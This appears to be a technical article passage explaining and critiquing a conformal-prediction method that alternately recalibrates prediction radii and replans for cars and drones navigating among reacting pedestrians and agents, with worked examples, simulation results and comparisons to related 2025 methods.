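Mirzaeedodangeh, Lindemann and colleagues replace the distance formula with a bound on how far a change of plan can move the other agents. A policy here is a plan, a sequence of accelerations or other controls that the ego agent fixes before it sets off. The nonconformity score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's real and forecast positions during the run, so the prediction region is a tube of constant radius r around the forecast path.

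The method works in episodes:

1. Start with a radius that is known to be safe, even if it is much too large.
2. Find the cheapest plan that keeps the car at the required distance from every path in the tube.
3. Run this plan many times and record how the others move.
4. Compute the critical value q of the new errors.
5. Choose the next radius by adding to q the most that the coming change of plan could add to the errors. Then return to step 2.

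Step 5 depends on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meets the car under the old plan and under the new one. The method assumes a known number β_T such that the pedestrian's two paths are always at most β_T times the largest difference between the two plans at any step apart. Each error can therefore grow by at most that amount. If 90% of the errors were at most q under the old plan, at least 90% are at most q plus that amount under the new one.

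This creates a circular problem, because the next radius depends on the next plan and the next plan depends on the next radius. If π*(r) is the plan for radius r and π_j is the current plan, the next radius must satisfy the implicit condition

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T ‖π*(r_{j+1}) − π_j‖,

where the double bars mean the largest difference at any step. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies it, which means running the planner for each candidate.

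The other solution is a formula. It needs a second Lipschitz bound, L_U, on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. The product κ = β_T L_U is the gain, which limits how many metres the others can move for each metre of change in the radius. The condition becomes r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|, and if κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q_j + κ r_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j, so that the radius shrinks or stays the same;
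- (q_j − κ r_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j, so that it grows.

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the measured critical value is 1 metre and κ is 0.25. The next radius is (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The radius has dropped by 0.8 metres, so the pedestrian may move up to 0.2 metres further from the forecast, and the 0.2 metres added to the measured value covers this. Using the measured 1 metre directly would be unsafe, because the car would pass a metre closer and the critical value could rise to 1.25 metres.

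When the radius has to grow, the formula makes it larger than the measured critical value. With a radius of 1 metre, a critical value of 1.3 metres and the same κ, the next radius is 1.4 metres. If κ were 0.9, the next radius would be 4 metres.

### Safe in every episode, but not always convergent

The safety theorem covers each new plan before anyone runs it. If the radius satisfies the implicit condition and the planner finds a plan, then with a chosen confidence over the random draw of calibration runs, the plan is safe with at least the target probability. This guarantee holds in each episode, even if the radius never converges.

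To reach this confidence, the method uses a slightly higher critical value than ordinary conformal prediction. For 90% safety with 95% confidence and 1,000 runs, the critical value is the 939th smallest error. But the confidence applies to each episode separately, so over 20 episodes the permitted 5% chances of a bad calibration sample could add up to 100%. Reducing each chance to 0.25% would keep the total to at most 5%, and the critical value would only rise to the 955th smallest error.

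A 90% target also allows 100 unsafe runs in every 1,000. If a carmaker wanted at most 0.1% unsafe runs, the formula for the critical value would require about 1.5 million runs per episode. That number is so high mainly because the formula is loose, and an exact calculation would require only about 3,000 runs.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns a radius r* for which the resulting plan produces a critical value equal to r* itself. They prove that, apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the radius's distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.25 this factor is 2/3, so the distance shrinks by at least a third each episode.

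The condition is stricter than necessary when sampling error is negligible. A radius above r* then never drops below it, and each shrinking step multiplies its distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. A radius below r* jumps to r* or above in one step and then shrinks. However, sampling error can keep pushing the radius below r*, and a larger κ then becomes a problem because each correction may overshoot.

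### A pedestrian and five drones

In the first simulation, a car has to pass a pedestrian within five seconds and keep at least 0.8 metres away. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. The forecast leaves out this reaction by design. The target is 90%, with 1,000 runs per episode.

Both versions of the method kept their coverage at the target in every episode while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres. A method that recalibrated each time without the added margin eventually reached a stable radius, but its tubes contained almost none of the real paths in early episodes. Two methods that never recalibrated had smaller radii of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

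These failures are so extreme partly because the simulated pedestrian is very predictable. Random noise moves the pedestrian only about 11 centimetres in each direction over the whole run, so a slightly stronger reaction puts almost every path outside the tube. Leaving the tube isn't necessarily dangerous in this simulation, because the pedestrian always steps away from the car. The test is therefore good evidence that the added margin preserves coverage, but weaker evidence that it prevents collisions.

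In the second simulation, an ego drone flew among five others, with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one episode and to about 1 metre after five. The ego drone flew straighter and made more progress towards its goal. Coverage stayed above 90%, and every method tested, including those without the margin, was safe in 100% of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among similarly careful drones, so changes in the ego drone's plan barely affected them. The test shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but not whether the margin improves safety, since the methods without it were just as safe.

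The gain in this test was 0.6, almost twice the limit in the convergence theorem, so the theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled. The radius probably settled because it started far above its final value and so mostly shrank.

But recalibration without the margin oddly settled at a larger radius, even though both rules stop only where the radius equals the critical value, and a true gain of 0.6 allows only one such radius. Sampling error may explain this, because with 200 runs the critical value is the third-largest error, which varies a lot from sample to sample.

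The drone test also computes a critical value for each of the five drones separately and uses the largest. In general this doesn't give 90% coverage for all five together. If each drone left its tube in a different 10% of runs, some drone would be outside in half of them. The small sample prevents this here. Each drone exceeds its critical value in at most two of the 200 runs, so at least one drone does so in at most ten. A binomial calculation then gives 90% joint coverage under the current plan with about 99% confidence. With many more runs, this would no longer hold in general, and it would be better to score each run by the largest error of any drone.

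### What the engineers must already know

The method has to start from a safe radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues argue that engineers can usually choose one large enough for any plan the car might follow. That is reasonable in open space, but in a dense merge a radius that large may leave no feasible plan, so the first episode could not begin.

The sensitivity bounds are harder to obtain. The published formula for β_T compounds the agents' sensitivities over the time steps, so β_T grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives about 190, even counting only distances of at least 0.8 metres. This means that changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second could move the pedestrian by up to about 190 metres. But the pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 metre per second, so it amounts to at most 5 metres over the whole run. With β_T this large,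 κ could not realistically stay below 1.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating both bounds by trying plans for a range of radii. This is easy in a simulator, but the guarantee then depends on how well the simulated people match real ones. Doing it on a road would mean driving some of the small-radius plans before anyone knows whether they are safe.

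Some reactions have no useful Lipschitz bound. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross before or after the car may change their mind because of a tiny difference in its speed, and end up several metres from where they would have been. A measure of shift such as Prashar's could allow for this, since such a difference changes few pedestrians' minds, but the Lipschitz bound has to hold for every pedestrian. The plan can also jump, for example when a slightly larger radius makes it better to pass behind the pedestrian than in front. The search version of the method can handle a jump in the plan, but the formula assumes that the plan never jumps.

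The theory also covers only plans fixed in advance, so the newer method gives up the 2023 planner's constant replanning to get a guarantee that allows for other agents' reactions. In the drone test, a safety filter adjusts the controls during flight, but it uses the ego drone's own state and the fixed forecasts, not the other drones' actual positions.

### Is it the first method with such a guarantee?

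Two other groups published methods in 2025 that alternate between planning and calibration. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, do this in simulation before the robot moves. The robot makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, calibrates on the simulated paths and plans again. Real people don't have to encounter an untested plan, but the calibration is only as accurate as the simulated reactions. The tests used the same model of human motion for the planner's simulations and for the people the robot then met, so they don't show how well the method works when the model is wrong.

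Their safety theorem applies only if this loop converges. Its guaranteed probability is 1 minus the failure probability added up over every person and every time step. In their main test, with a 5% failure probability, ten people and five steps, that is 1 − 2.5, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. In practice, the regions contained a person's whole predicted path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for regions calibrated without the robot present. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 cases with the first set of regions and 99 of 100 with the second, so the better coverage didn't make it measurably safer.

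Binny and Dixit also recalibrate between episodes, as Lindemann's group does, but they start with a radius of zero. Their safety guarantee applies once the process has reached a fixed point, and they prove convergence only if a product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. To damp oscillations, they move the radius only part of the way to each new critical value. In one test they moved it 80% of the way, the same fraction as Lindemann's formula for shrinking gives at κ = 0.25. Stopping short leaves a safety margin when the radius is shrinking, but it leaves the radius too small when it is growing, as it must from zero. Lindemann's formula for growing instead overshoots the critical value.

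Their results show why the episodes before convergence matter. In a simulation with three agents, a version that also retrained the predictor aimed to miss 10% of positions, but it missed 71% after the first calibration and 27% after the second. It reached the target only in the fourth episode. Without retraining, the regions seemed to settle but began changing again when Binny and Dixit ran the process for longer. A guarantee that applies only at a fixed point would not have covered either case.

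In their June 2026 paper at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs were the first valid safety guarantees in such interactive settings. As worded, this claim is too broad, because Huang and colleagues, whom they cite, already had a conditional guarantee, and older planners get guarantees by assuming the worst possible reactions. It is more convincing to say that, of the three methods that alternate planning and calibration, only theirs guarantees the safety of each new plan before the process has converged. That guarantee still requires a safe starting radius and valid sensitivity bounds.
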